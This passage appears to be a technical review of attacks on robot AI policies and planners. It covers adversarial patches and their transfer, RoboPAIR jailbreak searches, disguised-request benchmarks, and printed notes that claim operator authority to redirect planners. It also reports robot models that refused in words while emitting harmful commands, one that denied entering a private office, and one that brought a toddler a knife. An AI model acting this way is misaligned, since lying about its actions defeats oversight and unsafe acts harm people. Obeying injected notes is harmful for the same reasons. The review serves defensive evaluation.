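Lu, Chen and colleagues see strong agreement between simulation and reality, but the π0 results do not show it. Even with only ten attempts per row, chance is unlikely to explain any of the real-world losses except the one from electromagnetic stripes. A possible reason for the mismatch is that the simulated interference was milder than the real interference. LIBERO may also overstate π0's robustness, because a policy that remembers where objects stood in training can complete many LIBERO tasks with a poor view.

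In the microphone tests, the researchers appended a spoken command to ignore the instruction and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT then failed almost every simulated attempt, while π0 still completed 78%. They attribute the difference to OpenVLA-OFT's greater attention to language. But irrelevant clauses had nearly the same effect on OpenVLA-OFT in the tests by Chen, Li and colleagues described earlier, so its failures may have come from the extra words rather than from following the command.

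Damaged camera images were a common weakness in these experiments, affecting all four policies tested on the real arm. This weakness carries over to closed robots more readily than a computed patch does, because glare spoils the image before any model receives it. The effect on a particular robot depends on its cameras and on what it does when they fail.

### What lost access costs

*Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied what the attacker had access to and kept the robot and tasks the same. In 560 physical trials on artificial tissue, a surgical robot had to either remove a fragment from a wound or insert a needle for a stitch. Its policy was π0 or one of two smaller designs without a language model, ACT and Diffusion Policy. Every attack altered the camera image digitally and used the weights of some policy.

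The attack that needs the most computation calculates a new change for each live image. A second attack needs less computation because it calculates a single change in advance from the training images and applies it to every live image. A third trains a small network in advance, which then produces a change for each live image in a few thousandths of a second. The table combines results from both tasks and all three policies for attacks meant only to make the robot fail.

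| Attack | Successes in 60 attempts | Excess failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | – |
| Random noise | 40 | 7% |
| One change computed in advance | 17 | 60% |
| New change computed for each image | 0 | 100% |
| Change produced by the trained network | 0 | 100% |

Without the live image, the excess failure caused by the attack fell from 100% to 60%. The drop varied by policy. On wound cleaning, the fixed change made π0 fail every time, but ACT still succeeded six times in ten. For π0, computing a new change took about three seconds per image, which may be too slow for a robot in motion.

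Jin and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker also lacks the victim's weights. They built attacks on ACT and applied them to π0 during suturing. The fixed change transferred poorly, but the trained network still disrupted π0, even though ACT and π0 have very different designs.

The attack transferred partly because the network had trained on the same 100 suturing demonstrations as both policies. A network trained on wound cleaning transferred much less well when used against π0 during suturing. An outsider attacking a commercial robot would normally have neither its weights nor its demonstrations. The network also makes broad changes to brightness and contrast, which are easier to see than the noise in the control runs. Without a control that changes brightness and contrast by the same amount, it is hard to tell how much of the transfer comes from the attack and how much from the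 image looking unfamiliar.

Making the robot move in a chosen direction was harder than making it fail. Even the best attack shifted the targeted joint's movement by less than 5% per step on average, and several others shifted it slightly in the wrong direction.

### Reading a failed transfer

Suppose Physical Intelligence had kept π0.5 private and an outside tester had only π0. The tester computes the larger DRIFT patch on π0 and tries it on π0.5. *DRIFT* reports an excess failure of 8.9% in this case, hardly more than the 6.5% for a random pattern, so the tester might well report that π0.5 resists the attack. If the company computed the patch on π0.5 itself, the excess failure would be 99.3%.

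Between these two policies, both from the same company, direct transfer fails but method transfer succeeds almost completely. A closed robot that is unaffected by every card built on open policies may therefore still be easy to attack for anyone who has its weights. The cards may fail because they were built on an unsuitable surrogate or put in the wrong place. Tae and Lee conclude that an effective attack needs gradients from the deployed policy, but their evidence is limited to patches over the gripper and to these two models. Liu, Lin and colleagues rebuilt DRIFT on FastWAM and placed it under the target object, and that version did transfer to π0.

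The success of a white-box attack does not show that an outsider could attack a closed robot. The outsider cannot compute the closed policy's gradients, and a patch built using a substitute model may have no effect on the robot. Many of these attacks also alter the image after it leaves the camera, and someone with that much control over a robot's software could stop it more simply by sending a black image.

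Even DRIFT, which Tae and Lee intend as a sticker, was tested only as pixels pasted into simulated images. Strong JPEG compression reduced the excess failure it caused on π0 to 12% or less on three suites and to about 20% on LIBERO-Long. Tae and Lee recovered part of the effect by accounting for the compression when they computed the patch, which raised it from 2% to 28.7% in one test. An outsider who does not know how a closed robot processes its images cannot make that adjustment.

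The robot's maker can rebuild an attack for its own policy, and it also has access to the policy's gradients. Attacks that work are more likely to be published, so the published results do not prove that every policy would fail. But π0 seemed robust until someone designed an attack around the way it generates movements, so a maker has little reason to trust that its own policy is resistant until it has tried an attack designed for that policy.

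## What closed robots share with open policies and what they add

The makers of closed robots publish only some of the information an outsider needs to judge how closely their models resemble OpenVLA or π0. A commercial robot has planners, motion controllers and stop functions that LIBERO leaves out, so a successful attack on the policy does not always cause harm.

### The published designs

The table compares two open policies with the closed models of Google DeepMind and Figure. "Disclosed" means the maker has described the component. "Inferred" means the entry is based on a related model from the same maker, and "unknown" means the answer is unclear from the maker's announcements and model cards.

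| Component | OpenVLA; π0 | Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | SigLIP and DINOv2; SigLIP | Unknown | Partly disclosed: two separate image networks |
| Language model | Llama 2; Gemma | Inferred: a Gemini model | Disclosed: part of an unnamed open model with 7 billion parameters |
| Training data | Pooled public robot data; the company's own data plus public data | Inferred: several kinds of robot, plus public text, images and video | Disclosed: about 500 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations for the first version |
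| Action head | Tokens; flow matching | Unknown | Disclosed: a small transformer that outputs continuous movements |
| Cameras | One; two or three | Unknown | Disclosed: head cameras, plus palm cameras in Helix 02 |
| Planner | None | Disclosed for 2: Gemini Robotics ER 2. Inferred for 2.5 | Disclosed: the 7-billion-parameter model interprets the task |
| Low-level controller | Depends on the robot | Unknown | Disclosed for Helix 02: a neural network running 1,000 times a second |

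The Google column contains little because Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its list of technical summaries, has no entry for the VLAs Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5. The inferences come from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), which describes their predecessor. Google built that VLA on Gemini and trained it on data from three robots: the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. It can write short thoughts in ordinary language, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it moves. Google DeepMind also describes 2.5 as using reasoning to adapt its behaviour, which suggests some continuity, but Google may have replaced any component since 2025.

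Figure has published more about Helix. Its February 2025 announcement described two networks: a large model that interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a smaller one, with 80 million parameters, that issues movement commands 200 times a second. The large model sends the small one a list of numbers, not a written instruction. Helix 02, which Figure described in January 2026, added touch sensors in the fingertips and a third network, of about 10 million parameters, for balance and whole-body coordination.

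Many humanoids split the work similarly, with one model planning and a VLA issuing commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). How the two models communicate matters for safety. In the system built around Gemini Robotics 1.5, the planner sends the VLA instructions in ordinary language, so a separate program could read an instruction such as "put the knife in the toy box" and block it. Helix's networks pass numbers to each other instead, which are much harder to check.

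Other humanoid makers have chosen different designs:

- Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute described a policy for the Atlas humanoid in August 2025. It has 450 million parameters, takes images, joint measurements and an instruction, and generates movements by flow matching, as π0 does.
- 1X described a world model for its NEO humanoid in January 2026. A video model with 14 billion parameters predicts what the robot will see as it does the task, and a second network works out the movements that would produce that video.
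- Apptronik's Apollo 2 can run Gemini Robotics 2, so the company that builds the body need not be the one that builds the model. Parada also thanks Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners.

Atlas uses flow matching, which gives some reason to expect that attack methods developed on open policies would also work on it. Tae and Lee designed their DRIFT attack around flow matching, and Boston Dynamics could try to rebuild the attack using Atlas's weights. There is much less reason to expect a patch computed on π0 to work unchanged on Atlas, because the two policies have different training data, cameras and bodies. For NEO, a researcher would first have to decide whether to attack the predicted video or the network that turns it into movements.

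### Closed products with open ancestors

Figure has said that the large model in the first Helix began as an open-source, open-weight vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. An attacker may therefore be able to download the base model of a closed humanoid, but Figure did not name it. OpenVLA's base model, Prismatic-7B, is about the same size, but this is very weak evidence that Helix and OpenVLA share an origin, because several other open models available at the time were also about that size. It is unknown whether Helix 02 still uses the same base model.

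An attack developed on the model that a closed robot's policy was built from might still fail on the robot. Figure trained Helix's two networks together, so learning to produce movements also changed the large model. Pang and colleagues found that patches developed on OpenVLA's direct ancestor transferred to OpenVLA, but patches developed on PaliGemma barely affected its descendant π0.5.

Helix's smaller network is a further obstacle because it processes images through its own convolutional network, whose early training took place entirely in simulation. A patch computed on the open ancestor might make the large model misidentify the eggplant, but the small network would still receive its own view of the table. To pull the hand off course, the patch would have to affect the small network too, or distort the numbers the large model sends to the small one enough to have the same result.

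Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 combines technology from Gemini Robotics 1.5 with Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Its 2025 predecessor also used Gemma. Google DeepMind does not say in the model card which version of Gemma the new model uses. Gemma 3 has a version of the SigLIP vision encoder, while Gemma 3n, which is made for phones and other small devices, has MobileNet-V5. On-Device 2 therefore may or may not share a vision encoder with OpenVLA or π0.

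According to the card, On-Device 2 takes text, images and measurements of the robot's joints, and outputs movements as numbers. This doesn't reveal what kind of action head the model uses, because OpenVLA's tokens are also converted to numbers before they reach the motors.

The same card shows why ordinary failures matter for closed models too. With more training data for each task, On-Device 2's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the low-cost SO-101 arm and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a two-armed Dexmate robot. Even at its best, the SO-101 had a clean failure rate of 46.7%, so a patch that raised the failure rate to 70% would have an excess failure of only about 44%.

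If a closed robot's policy is known to derive from an open one, outsiders have fewer surrogate models to choose from. The maker then has reason to test adversarial patches computed on the open policy before selling the robot, because anyone else could compute them too.

### Do weaknesses move between bodies along with skills?

Gemini Robotics 1.5 controls ALOHA, the Franka arms and Apollo with one set of weights. It can also do tasks on one robot that it learned only from another robot's data, so it presumably has an internal representation of the task that does not depend on the robot's body. An image that corrupts this representation on ALOHA should then also disrupt its control of Apollo.

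Google DeepMind's experiments support the first half of this argument. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* compares three versions of the model. One was trained on data from a single robot, another on data from all three robots in the usual way, and the last with a method called Motion Transfer, which is meant to align the robots' movements. The team tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Models trained on a single robot did poorly, while the version with Motion Transfer did significantly better.

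The benefit of training on other robots' data varied by robot. ALOHA already had plenty of data, and other robots' data helped it mainly when the team used Motion Transfer. The Apollo humanoid had little data and gained the most from other robots' data, but Motion Transfer added less. The team suggests that the method may align robots less well when their bodies differ greatly. If weaknesses transfer through the same alignment, they should transfer more easily between ALOHA and the Franka arms than from either to Apollo.

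The second half of the argument does not follow from these results. The benchmark measures progress and success, and two robots can share a skill without failing on the same images. A patch might depend on the angle of ALOHA's cameras, or it might disrupt the last steps of the computation, where the model produces different commands for each body. Training on several robots could even remove a weakness, because features that work from many viewpoints may depend less on any single visual cue. The open policies give another reason for caution, since Fu and colleagues' patch had very different effects on four versions of UniVLA with the same origin.

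Google could test the argument with the versions it has already trained, with and without Motion Transfer. It would compute a patch on ALOHA and show it, unchanged, to the Franka arms under each version. Suppose the patch causes 60% excess failure on ALOHA in both versions. If it causes 20% on the Franka arms without Motion Transfer and 45% with it, then Motion Transfer spreads weaknesses between robots as well as skills. If it causes 20% in both, the common encoder is probably enough to explain why the patch works on both robots. Excess failure is the right measure because Motion Transfer also changes how often the robot succeeds without an attack.

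The company could run much of this test in simulation, where it carried out over 90% of the trial runs during the model's development. The team reports that its simulator ranks models in much the same order as tests on real robots do, which makes it useful for choosing between models. But that ranking covers ordinary tasks, and a printed patch may not do the same damage in simulation as on a real robot.

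Even if weaknesses transfer between robot bodies, that would not show that they transfer from OpenVLA to Gemini Robotics 2.5. Transfer between bodies would matter most to someone with access to one robot running Google's model, who could look for failures there and try them on a different robot with the same weights. Google DeepMind presents 2.5 as a model for any type of robot, from tabletop machines to humanoids, so one reliable adversarial patch could affect many products.

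### What stands between a misled policy and harm

Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together able to prevent an accident. The safeguards protect more when they fail for different reasons. If a planner and a collision detector each miss half of the dangerous cases independently, a quarter get past both. If they miss the same half because both use the same camera image and the same patch fools them, half get past both.

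#### Planners

A planner can reject a harmful instruction before the VLA receives it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to a VLA and asks a person for help when uncertain. The planner's check depends on the meaning of the task, so it does little against a card that leaves the plan "put eggplant into pot" unchanged but makes the gripper move towards the edge of the table.

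The planner can still detect that the task has gone wrong. In Google's 2025 system, it checks whether each step has succeeded before starting the next. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports the following failures on long tasks when nobody attacked the robot.

| Cause of failure | General model as planner (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Robotics planner (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
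| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

A better planner halved the total number of failures, mainly by making fewer planning mistakes. But the VLA still caused 9% of the failures that occurred with it, and a patch could cause more. The planner might detect those failures and trigger another attempt, but the card would still be on the table. A planner that uses the same cameras might also misjudge whether the eggplant is in the pot.

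The VLA's written thoughts offer another chance to catch an error. In one example, a water bottle slips out of Apollo's right hand and lands near its left, and the next thought is to pick it up with the left hand. This helps the robot recover from accidents, and a supervisor can read the thoughts. However, the model writes them after seeing the same image a patch may have corrupted, then uses them as input when choosing its movements, so a wrong thought could make the next movement worse.

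#### Force and speed limits

A limit on speed or force works regardless of what caused a bad command. A moving arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is the mass that would hit someone and v is its speed. If m is 4 kilograms, the arm has 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules, one sixteenth as much, at 0.25 metres per second. A controller that the VLA cannot override must enforce the limit.

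Such limits cannot prevent every injury. A robot can scald someone by pouring boiling water slowly and gently, and a slow-moving robot can still cut someone with a knife. The limits also don't stop an attack from making the robot fail at its owner's task.

#### Collision avoidance and human detection

A collision-avoidance system checks a planned path against the obstacles it knows about and changes or stops the movement if it would hit one. It protects better against an adversarial patch if it uses depth sensors or force measurements than if it relies on the VLA's image features. It also has to permit some contact, since a robot must touch an object to pick it up.

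Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, according to Parada. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so the robot must react while the person is farther away than that plus its own stopping distance. Vision-language models can be slow for this job. The Gemini Robotics 1.5 team tested whether models could recognise the end of a task as it happened, and many took so long to answer that the scene had already changed.

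Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 found key moments in videos with 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. The test did not measure how quickly the model detects people, so 0.96 seconds is not a stopping time. But a person could walk about 1.5 metres in that time, which is a good reason to add a simpler, faster sensor that can stop the robot.

#### Emergency stops

An emergency stop lets a person override the robot, if someone is watching and can reach the button. On an arm bolted to a table, the stop can cut the power and apply brakes. A humanoid that loses power may fall on someone, so it needs a way to stop its task while keeping its balance or lowering itself to the ground. If the same neural network controls both the task and the balance, the emergency stop cannot simply switch that network off.

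#### Who has to install the safeguards

Some of these safeguards are recommendations to the buyer rather than parts of the model. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* named new ways of jailbreaking robots as a risk and recommended a separate planner for semantic safety and low-level controllers for collisions and force. The 2026 card for On-Device 2 also recommends balance and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. It reports safety tests on particular robots that measured collision rates, movement quality and performance in unfamiliar conditions. A company that puts the same model weights on another robot without the recommended controllers would have a more dangerous product.

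*LEASH* (2026) proposes a safety layer that can be added to nearly any robot in which a general AI model plans and acts. It contrasts the explicit limits of classical robot safety with hazards that depend on what objects and actions mean. Its planner and three checkpoints all follow the same safety policy, which keeps them from contradicting one another. If the policy omits a hazard, all of them may miss it, though an independent force limit would still apply.

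#### The safety claims for Gemini Robotics 2.5

In the announcement of Gemini Robotics 2.5, Parada says the model improves dexterity, reliability and safety in real-world environments. The ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark, from the same day, concerns harmful requests.

Google DeepMind gives more detail about ER 2, the planner from July, reporting significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people's safety. ER 2 complies with the company's policies on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it builds on. Better results on such tests make some accidents less likely, but they do not show that the VLA resists adversarial patches. A robot that has become much better at stopping for people could still miss the pot whenever a certain card lies beside it.

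### Misled plans and completed attacks

Safeguards can stop a robot after an attack has changed its plan, so a single success rate doesn't show how far the attack got. Liu and colleagues therefore separate planning-level success, where the robot's plan changes to serve the attacker's goal, from execution-level success, where the robot physically achieves that goal.

Suppose someone leaves a note on the table telling the robot to throw the eggplant into the bin, and a researcher runs 100 attempts with the note in view. The planner adopts the attacker's goal in 60 of them. A safety monitor stops 30 of those plans, and the VLA gets the eggplant into the bin in 24 of the remaining 30. The attack's success rate is 60% at the planning level and 24% at the execution level.

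With P for the planning rate, S for the share of misled plans that the monitor stops and V for the share of the remaining plans that the VLA completes, the execution rate is

P × (1 − S) × V = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24

Without the monitor, the attacker would have succeeded in 48 attempts, assuming that the VLA did equally well on the plans the monitor stopped.

A second robot could have the same two rates with a weaker monitor and a clumsier VLA. Its planner also adopts the attacker's goal in 60 attempts, but its monitor stops only 12 of the plans, and its VLA completes 24 of the remaining 48. If both makers install a better VLA that completes 95% of the plans it receives, execution-level success rises to 28.5% on the first robot and 45.6% on the second. Researchers should therefore also report how many plans the monitor stopped, because a VLA's clumsiness offers less protection as the VLA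 improves.

They also need clean runs, because a monitor that stops half of all plans, including the owner's, does not distinguish attacks from normal plans. Stopping a bad plan also does not complete the original task. In all 60 of the first robot's misled attempts, the eggplant ends up in the bin or stays on the table instead of reaching the pot, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the robot's work succeeds every time.

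Repeated attempts also change the risk. If each attempt on the first robot has an independent 24% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. If the monitor instead stops every plan that involves a knife and allows every plan that involves a vegetable, the knife attack fails however often it is repeated, while the eggplant attack always gets past the monitor. In tests with equal numbers of each, this monitor would still stop half of the plans overall.

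These rates suit attacks that change the robot's goal. A patch that disrupts only the VLA can have a planning rate of zero and still make every attempt fail, so researchers should report its excess failure separately, along with any collisions or dangerous movements.

### Errors that outlast the patch

A safeguard may act only after the robot has made several bad movements. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this delay matters by removing a patch partway through a task and letting the robot continue with clean images.

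The tests ran OpenVLA-OFT in simulation from 100 starting positions on each of LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal. The attack patch covered 5% of the image and appeared in both camera views. When it stayed in view for the whole attempt, success fell from 91% to 9% on Long and from 94% to 20% on Goal. With a random patch, success was 80% on Long and 95% on Goal.

For the main experiment, they determined when the patch began to have a sustained effect on the robot's movements, then removed it at that point or up to two seconds later. One control run received random movement errors, each as large as the error the patch had caused. Another received errors of the same size that always pushed in the same direction. All runs had the same amount of time left to finish. The table shows how often the robot completed the LIBERO-Long task after the disturbance ended.

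| Time from first sustained effect to removal | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Random errors of equal size | Equal errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

Clean runs always succeeded in these comparisons. After two seconds, the gap between the adversarial patch and equal errors in one direction was 50.7 percentage points, with a 95% range of 37.7 to 62.3. The loss therefore cannot come only from the patch covering part of the image, the size of the errors or their steady push in one direction. Wu and colleagues do not identify what else about the robot's path made recovery so difficult.

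On LIBERO-Goal, 93.5% of attempts still recovered after 0.4 seconds of exposure to the patch, but only 39.3% did after two seconds. The researchers also found a lasting effect on the original OpenVLA, which produces movement tokens, although in that test they compared the patch only with a random one. The two policies share a base model, so these results are weak evidence about a robot with a different base model.

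The "lasting" damage was not necessarily permanent. No object left the work area, and every failed attempt ended because time ran out, so some of the robots might have finished with more time. A closed robot trained on more recoveries from mistakes might also do better. The study did not test printed patches or real robots. With a real robot, a brief error could break a glass, and extra time would not help.

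Wu and colleagues also trained versions of OpenVLA-OFT to act correctly while the patch remained visible. On Long, their recovery version completed 47.4% of attempts when it took over after 0.4 seconds, but only 20.5% when it took over after two seconds. On Goal, the figures were 88.1% and 39.3%. Without this training, the policy completed 7.7% on Long and 21.4% on Goal. Simpler training on patched images worked about as well, so the delay made much more difference than the choice between these training methods. The test used only 26 starting positions on Long and 28 on Goal.

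Someone carrying a patterned bag past a robot might therefore disrupt its task even after the bag has gone. A human detector could stop the robot while the person is close, but if the same policy then continues from where it stopped, it may not recover in time. The robot could instead return its arm to a familiar starting position and look at the table again before continuing. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but it seems promising for failures that leave the objects within reach, and the robot would not need to recognise the patch.

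## Direct tests of closed models and commercial robots

The most relevant experiment would take an adversarial patch computed on an open VLA and show it, unchanged, to a vendor's closed VLA. None of the patch studies by Fu, Lu, Pang, Tae and their colleagues includes this test. They all attacked policies with downloadable weights. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, none of the 25 VLA titles names a closed robot model. Such a test may still exist, because a title can omit the model that was attacked, the survey only covers work up to 15 August 2026, and a vendor could have run the experiment without publishing it.

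Researchers have tested closed systems directly in other ways, mostly through channels that the maker leaves open to strangers: spoken or written instructions, text in front of the camera, and the robot's wireless connection.

### What a patch test could look like

Some vendors and their customers already have everything needed to run the missing test. In a pilot with Mercedes-Benz, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked parts and packed them into kits. A Gemini Robotics ER planner tracked progress, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. EconoTimes reports that 96% of the pick-and-pack operations succeeded, so the failure rate without an attack was 4%.

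With so few ordinary failures, even a mildly harmful patch would be easy to detect. Suppose the robot failed 20 of 500 operations with a scrambled control card beside the bin, and 50 of another 500 with a patch computed on an open policy. The failure rate would have risen by 6 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 3 to 9. The same rise would be indistinguishable from chance variation on the low-cost arm that failed 46.7% of its tasks with Gemini Robotics On-Device 2.

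### RoboPAIR on the Go2 and the Jackal

In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wordings that make a robot's language model accept a harmful request. A chatbot jailbreak only has to produce forbidden text, but a robot jailbreak must also produce commands the robot can carry out. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) explains that jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions the robot does not have.

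RoboPAIR uses one language model to propose a wording for a harmful request, which the robot's model answers. A second model scores how fully the answer complies with the request, and a third checks whether the robot could execute it. The first model uses both results to revise the wording, and the cycle repeats. The procedure needs no gradients, so it can work through the same channel a customer uses.

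The researchers tried it on three systems with different levels of access.

| System | Language model | Attacker's access | Jailbreak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, Nvidia's driving model, in simulation | Dolphins itself, which is open | White-box | 100% |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot | GPT-4o as planner | Gray-box | 100% |
| Unitree Go2, a quadruped | GPT-3.5, built into the product | Black-box | 100% |

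According to *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, RoboPAIR needed only days to reach these rates. A rate of 100% means that the search eventually found a working sentence for each harmful request, not that every sentence it tried worked. An attacker with one chance to shout at a robot in the street would succeed less often.

RoboPAIR is good evidence for method transfer because the same procedure worked on an open driving model and on two robots with closed language models. It is much weaker evidence for direct transfer because the program ran a new search on each system. The language models are also several generations old, and the Go2 used their output to select built-in skills, such as walking to a place, rather than to control individual movements.

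A jailbreak study needs to measure how often the robot accepts undisguised harmful requests, as a counterpart to the clean failure rate. If the robot already accepts most of them, a jailbreak can add very little. The same article describes the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower built on the Go2 platform, which shot flames at a YouTuber after he told it to by voice command, without a jailbreak.

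A robot's verbal reply can also mislead testers. Huang and colleagues describe earlier experiments, called BadRobot, in which a language model refused an instruction in its reply but still produced the commands to carry it out. A tester who read only the reply would have counted the attack as a failure.

The Go2 was still a target in 2026, when speakers demonstrated an attack on one at the Black Hat security conference. Unlike a simulation, a live demonstration can show that an attack works on a real product at least once, but not how often it works.

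### Requests that need no disguise

On 18 September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, a benchmark that measures how general-purpose models respond when someone openly asks for something dangerous. The researchers put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open VLA MolmoAct2 in control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly requested five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials.

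Twenty of the 22 refusals came from one model refusing one task. If the researchers divided the trials evenly, each model attempted each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time. The other 280 trials produced only two refusals, or 0.7%. The overall 7% rate therefore seems to reflect one model reliably recognising one danger rather than a general tendency to refuse.

An arm that doesn't refuse may still fail to complete the attack, for example by dropping the knife or knocking over the bottle. Refusal rates also mean different things for different models, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can decline in words, while a VLA trained only to produce movements may have no way to refuse except by staying still.

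Models can also do harm that nobody asked for. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

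The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 30% failure rate doesn't predict how often the robot would fail in real homes. An attack study would still have to subtract this baseline. If a planted note raised the failure rate from 30% to 50%, the excess failure would be 29%, because 20 of the 70 trials in every 100 that would otherwise have succeeded now fail.

In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations although it knew or suspected that it had. After an attack, researchers should therefore check where the robot and the objects ended up rather than rely on the model's own account.

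General models can now run robot arms, which also changes what outsiders can test. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which Astra did better at manipulation than the best VLAs. Anyone with a robot arm and an account can connect such a model to the arm. A laboratory could therefore test an attack on a closed model that moves a real arm by computing a patch on MolmoAct2, laying it beside the pot and running the same task with Astra in control.

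This would be the nearest substitute for the missing test, although the result might not carry over to Gemini Robotics 2.5 or Helix. A general model may process camera images less often than a VLA does and choose from a short list of movements. A patch that shifts OpenVLA's gripper a little at every step would then have far fewer chances to disrupt the task. But a patch that makes the model misidentify the pot in the first image could cause the whole attempt to fail.

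### ASIMOV-Jailbreak and the vendor's own numbers

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November 2026, falls between RoboPAIR's tailored wordings and RoboHarm's undisguised requests. According to EconoTimes, it measures whether robotics systems resist instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine task. A hypothetical example is a request to tidy the kitchen by pouring drain cleaner into an empty lemonade bottle. Each step is an ordinary chore, but someone could later drink from the bottle.

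Google DeepMind published two jailbreak resistance figures together, 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner from July. It did not say that the 99.5% was a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, so there is no basis for quoting it as one. Neither figure is for Gemini Robotics 2.5. The company described Argon as a simulation engine that helped speed up the development of 2.5.

If both figures come from the same set of requests, the improvement is large. Out of 1,000 disguised requests, 180 would get past ER 2 and five would get past Argon. A persistent attacker would still have some chance. Suppose each rewording of a request succeeds independently at the average rate. After 20 rewordings, the attacker would have succeeded at least once with a probability of

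1 − 0.82²⁰ = 98% for ER 2, and 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 10% for Argon.

Real rewordings are not independent. A model that has recognised the drain cleaner may refuse every version, which would make the attacker's chances lower than this. But a program like RoboPAIR adapts its requests after each refusal, which would raise the attacker's chances. A fixed list of requests cannot show which effect is stronger, because somebody wrote the requests before seeing the model's answers.

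The precision of a score such as 99.5% depends on how many requests were tested. One failure in 200 requests and ten in 2,000 both give that score, but the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8% in the first case and is unlikely to exceed 0.9% in the second. For a robot that handles thousands of requests a week, the difference between those two limits matters more than the difference between scores of 99% and 99.5%.

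A vendor testing its own model can examine it before release, run successive versions under identical conditions, and fix the flaws it finds, none of which an outsider can do. The vendor also decides which of its results to publish, but because ASIMOV-Jailbreak is open source, other groups can publish their own. Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on similar requests, and the score may then rise faster than resistance to new tricks.

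Resistance should also be read alongside the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a planner that refused everything would score 100% on resistance and be useless. A fair test compares closely matched harmful and harmless requests, such as pouring drain cleaner into a lemonade bottle and pouring lemonade into one.

Google DeepMind described ASIMOV-Jailbreak as a test of jailbreak resistance, not as a broad measure of robot safety. An adversarial patch contains no request that a planner could refuse, so a model could score perfectly on the test and still fail completely against a patch.

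### Notes that a planner obeys

Liu and colleagues draw a useful distinction between a patch and physical prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves a note for the robot's camera to see. A patch corrupts what the model perceives, whereas with a note the model reads the text correctly but mistakenly gives it the user's authority.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, as robot planners. The user's command was to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. The researchers printed 20 notes intended to change the model's plan, placed each on a table of plastic fruit and vegetables, and photographed the table from above. They used three arrangements of the table and three versions of the command.

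Each model received a photograph and a command and returned a plan that named an object and a basket. An attack succeeded if the plan matched what the note was designed to produce. A robot arm stood at the table but never moved, so the study measured the planning rate, not the execution rate.

The table gives the share of successful attacks, averaged over the three commands.

| What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
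|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proposed a different sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradicted the user | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A friendly note with no instruction on it never produced a successful attack, so the attacks depended on the content of the notes, not the mere presence of paper. Rearranging the table made little difference, since a sentence means the same thing anywhere the camera can read it. Moving a patch, by contrast, sometimes removed most of its effect.

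The closed models were most vulnerable when the user spelled out the whole sorting rule. Attacks then succeeded in 31.8% of trials on GPT-4o and 41.2% on Gemini. Notes that proposed a different rule worked only in this condition. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite. Giving a misled robot longer instructions could therefore make the problem worse.

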